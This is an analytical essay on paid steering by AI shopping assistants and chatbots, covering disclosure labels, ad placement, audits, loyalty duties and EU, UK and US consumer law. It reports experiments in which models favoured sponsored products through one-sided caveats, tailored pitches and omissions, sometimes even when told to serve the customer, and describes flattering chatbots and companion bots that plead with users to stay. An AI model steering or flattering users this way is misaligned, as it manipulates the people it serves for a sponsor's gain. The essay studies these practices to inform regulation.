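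Researchers could compare the two kinds of agent by randomly assigning households to three groups for a year. One group would use an agent funded by a flat fee, another would use the same agent funded by sellers' commissions, and the third would shop as usual. The researchers would record what each household spent, which purchases it would undo, and how often the agent advised buying nothing. They would also offer the agent to most households in some towns and only a few in others, to see whether local sellers changed their prices. The two agent groups would probably differ first in how often the agent advised against buying, since an agent on commission earns nothing from that advice.

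## Disclosure, design rules and law

Users may be unable to tell an agent paid by commission from one paid a flat fee, so an obvious remedy is to make firms reveal who pays. Disclosure costs firms little and leaves people free to choose. It is meant to work in four steps: people see the label, understand that someone paid for the recommendation, consider this when they weigh the advice, and so choose better. Experiments on AI assistants from 2025 and 2026 suggest that each step can fail, and that the third is especially weak.

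### Where labels fail

Sellers often don't label their advertising. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that affiliate content, which earns its maker a commission on sales, carried a disclosure only about 10% of the time on YouTube and Pinterest. Users also miss labels that are present, as about half the users of Tang and colleagues' chatbot did. Holtz, commenting on that experiment, noted that its sample was fairly small and asked whether the same test on sponsored search results would come out differently.

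Firms can also change their labels at will. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced the word "Sponsored" on ChatGPT's advertisements with "Ad" and moved the label from the top left to the right-hand side (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label*, 2026). "Ad" is arguably the plainer word, but the effect of moving the label is unknown. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising trade body NAI, describes a Volkswagen advertisement under an answer about self-driving cars. One line states that advertisements do not influence answers, but the details of how ChatGPT chooses advertisements are behind a link that opens four more screens. Few users probably open these screens, just as few people open licence agreements.

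People can misunderstand a sponsorship label because it shows that somebody paid but not what they paid for. Volkswagen bought a space under the answer, while the sponsors in the e-book experiment got an assistant that argued for their books and played down the others. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers thought "Sponsored" described a book and did not connect it with the assistant's arguments. The models also used nearly the same techniques with the label as without it.

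The label that European law now requires on chatbots is even less informative. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew that.

People may understand a warning and still not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a flattering chatbot with no label, a plain AI label, a warning about flattery, or a warning that also described flattery's effects. The plain label changed nothing. The two warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 43rd, and made people slightly less likely to return. But they had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. In the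 e-book experiment, a label and an advance warning also left most of the steering in place.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether labels help shoppers choose better. The sponsored e-books were a random fifth of the catalogue, so a reader who avoided every labelled book would have missed some she would have loved. To test this, researchers would have to compare how satisfied people are with their purchases months later, with and without the label.

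### When labels work

Disclosure works better when it gives people information they lack. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants changed their views half as much once they had read the chatbot's instructions, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model, because they require ads to name the sponsor and, if targeted, explain the logic of the targeting. A shopping equivalent might read: "This shop pays us 8% if you buy from it, and we have told the assistant to mention it first."

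The disclosure combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, so it is unclear which part mattered. People may stop reading such disclosures once they have seen many of them. The disclosure also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so few firms would volunteer one. A firm could also write a misleading disclosure unless somebody checked it.

Labels can also improve where advertisements go. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 conversations with a chatbot and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. People compared the versions in pairs, sometimes with a "Sponsored" marker and sometimes without. The scores for overall preference add up to one, so 0.25 is average:

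| Place of the advertisement | Without a label | With a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People preferred the advertisement woven into the answer when it had no label, probably because it read smoothly. A company that tuned unlabelled advertisements to users' ratings would therefore learn to hide them. When the advertisement was labelled, people preferred it after the answer, where they also thought they would be most likely to click, so this placement suited both readers and advertisers. The study measured stated preferences, not purchases, but it suggests that compulsory labels could push companies to separate advertisements from answers, even if the labels don't change what anyone buys.

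### Rules that change what the assistant does

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from enough. They propose separating recommendations from commercial aims, limiting the techniques assistants may use, and introducing independent audits. Others would impose a duty of loyalty or give consumers better tools.

#### Separation

In a separated design, the system that writes the answer never receives the advertiser's text or any instruction to favour it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's advertising works this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google can show advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a weaker form of separation, which fetches ordinary and sponsored content separately, tags the sponsored text and lets users opt out,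 but then has one model blend the two into a single reply. The tag identifies the paid text to the model but does not stop that text from influencing the rest of the answer.

The evidence for fully separating advertising from an assistant's answers is fairly good. Drug advertisements placed in the same text as a medical question shifted many models' recommendations, and an assistant that described all the e-books neutrally sold far fewer sponsored ones than an assistant told to persuade. Separation could cost firms a lot. With the neutral assistant, a platform paid by commission would have lost more than half its income from the sponsored books. Separation also doesn't change the company's interests, and outsiders can't tell from a chat window whether the company has done it.

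#### Limits on techniques

A regulator could forbid an assistant to add caveats only to unsponsored products, or require it to describe every product at similar length. The e-book experiment offers indirect support for such rules. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to be subtle, the models tailored their pitch less and wrote fuller descriptions of the other books, and fewer people chose sponsored ones. Differences in technique accounted for about 57% of that drop. But the models chose these techniques themselves, so the analysis can't prove that banning them would have the same effect.

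Writing such a limit into an assistant's instructions costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is lost sales. Drafting the rule is harder, because it has to allow caveats that shoppers need, such as "The battery on this one is poor," and a firm that obeys a list of banned techniques may find another that isn't on it.

#### Audits of operators' instructions

An auditor would read the operator's instructions, ask the assistant the same questions with and without them, and compare which products and prices it gives and what it leaves out. Firms would have to pay for staff time, record every change to the instructions, and show the auditor commercial secrets. A single audit would achieve little, because an operator can rewrite an instruction in a minute.

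The experiments on sponsored flights show that this kind of test can detect steering, but not that audits change firms' conduct. Auditors would be tempted to have AI models grade the thousands of replies. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models as judges of advertisements and found that they reversed 31% of their decisions, on average, when the two versions swapped places. The most consistent model reversed 24%. Audits would be safer if they relied on things a program can count, such as how often the assistant named the cheapest suitable flight.

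#### Loyalty

A duty of loyalty obliges an agent to put its client's interests first, as a lawyer must. The most concrete version for AI is Article 26 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two lawyers at the firm William Fry, explains the article. The user would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a price she sets), or none. If the agent's provider were paid for proposing a purchase, or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose the conflict and get her confirmation, whichever option she had chosen.

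An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore reorder detergent unprompted, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time. This would make agents with conflicts of interest less useful, because people use agents to avoid being asked. But the rule is weaker than the duty of loyalty the lawyers call it, since an agent that recommends the worse detergent, admits to its commission and gets a tap on "Approve" has complied. The confirmation screen may fail as other labels do. Full loyalty would forbid the worse recommendation, and a firm could not achieve it by instruction alone, since some models kept favouring sponsors after researchers told them to serve the customer.

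#### Tools on the consumer's side

Shoppers can already ask an assistant to disregard sponsors, which worked well in tests. Software can also check an AI's answers for hidden advertising. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes two classifiers that do this from the text alone. A browser could run one at no cost to the seller. But if an assistant steers shoppers by leaving a product out, the classifier would have nothing to detect.

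A shopper's own agent could do more by comparing shops independently. Shops have tried to keep such agents away, but in August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity. Legal 500 reports that the court, on the evidence before it, treated the user who directs the agent as the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-crime law. All these tools help people who suspect a problem and have time to deal with it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, similarly argues that the Commission's proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

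### The industry's case

Companies answer that advertising pays for free access, and that a firm that tricks its customers will lose them. The first point has support. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, based on an unweighted poll of 409 adults in February 2026, concludes that the great majority will accept some advertisements in exchange for a free service. Their acceptance depends on how easy the advertisements are to ignore, how much they care about privacy and whether they believe the answers are unbiased. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, more than a third of whom worried about trust and objectivity, and concluded that users would tolerate only clearly disclosed advertisements.

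Funding free access is a reason to allow advertisements, but not to let sponsors influence a chatbot's answers. OpenAI already helps pay for ChatGPT's free tier with labelled advertisements outside its answers, so free access evidently doesn't require that influence.

The point about angry customers is weaker. People punish steering once they discover it, as some of the e-book readers did, but few of those readers had noticed it on their own. Firms therefore lose reputation mainly when they steer clumsily or disclose candidly. Warnings about flattery made people less keen to return, so a firm might prefer not to be candid.

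### How the law defines the wrong

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two kinds of AI influence, on pain of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The first must meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
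- They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies even without deception, but again requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

Most marketing falls outside the Act's first ban because it doesn't cause significant harm. An assistant that steers a reader to a different $7 novel may meet the other conditions, but it leaves nobody significantly worse off. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. The late-night coat discount also falls outside the second ban, because tiredness is not a matter of age, disability or economic situation. A chatbot that pushes payday loans on people it has identified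 as desperate is much more likely to be covered.

The phrase "aim or effect" partly covers software that finds a customer's weak moment by trial and error, which definitions based on intention handle badly. A firm using such software could still dispute whether it acted "purposefully".

#### Unfair-practices law

General consumer law reaches much further because it does not require significant harm. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which is still in force, bans a list of practices outright. It also bans misleading and aggressive practices that would probably change an average consumer's decision, and any practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts what consumers do. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a general safety net but notes that its framework predates the data and attention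 economy.

The UK has kept a similar structure in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide without going to court that a firm broke these rules, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires intent. Other statutes add more specific requirements. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that the company had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

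Regulators can also order design changes. The French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing tracking cookies took more effort than accepting them. The authority cited studies in which fewer people consented once a site put a "refuse all" button on the first screen. Unlike a label, the button gave people an easy way to act on what they wanted.

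#### Companion chatbots and addictive design

The early American laws on companion chatbots rely heavily on reminders. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice where a reasonable person might be misled. It also requires reminders every three hours to take a break for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither expressly bans messages such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people in the chat after 15 minutes, long before any three-hour reminder.

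The European Commission's clearest result so far on addictive design concerns a TikTok Lite scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and in August 2024 made TikTok's promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU legally binding. In the United States, dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed features of Instagram and Facebook to keep young people hooked.

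The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In the two-selves model, the switch lets the reflective self turn off automatic playback before the impulsive self gets involved. It helps only people who find and use it, so the default setting matters more than the switch.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published this proposal on 11 November 2026, and it is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply a year after the act enters into force. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and let the Commission itself fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The Commission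 estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of wasted time.

Article 10 of the draft Digital Fairness Act would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business, and the Commission could add designs to a list of practices that are always unfair. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. They also welcome the draft's clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, which would make it easier to bring a case against a companion app that pleads with users to stay.

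The protection for vulnerable people is narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses sensitive data such as health records. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment would have more broadly banned personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability. The tired customer with the coat would have to rely on Article 10. The rules on purchasing agents also exclude financial services, although some of the worst advice in the experiments was about payday loans.

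### One unlabelled recommendation in two jurisdictions

Suppose a runner with sore knees asks a chatbot which shoes to buy. The operator earns a commission from one brand, and the chatbot recommends that brand with no label. The runner buys a pair for $140, and they fit.

In the EU, a consumer authority would start with the directive's list of banned practices. Since 2022 this has included giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking, and the authority would not have to prove any effect on the runner. The operator could argue that a chat is not a search, but the authority would have a good reply, since the directive defines ranking without regard to the technology used. If that failed, the authority could allege a misleading omission, because the operator hid the commercial purpose of the recommendation. It would then have to show that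 the omission was likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the e-book experiment would be useful evidence that paid persuasion does so. The AI Act would add little, because the runner got a wearable pair of shoes and so suffered no significant harm.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably consider it deceptive for an AI assistant to recommend running shoes without disclosing that its operator earns a commission on them. The FTC has long treated advertisements that look like independent content as misleading, and a commission matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a recommendation. The agency would not have to prove that the shoes were bad. Its remedies are limited, however. For a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, it can usually order the operator to stop but can't impose a fine. The buyer can't sue under that act, though most states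 have consumer laws that allow private claims.

If the operator adds a clear "Sponsored" label but also instructs the chatbot to mention a drawback of every rival shoe, regulators in Europe and the United States can no longer simply argue that the advertisement was hidden. A European authority could still argue that the one-sided caveats mislead, or that they fall short of professional diligence and distort the runner's choice. The US Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the true but selective remarks created a false impression, or that the runner suffered a substantial injury even though his shoes are comfortable.
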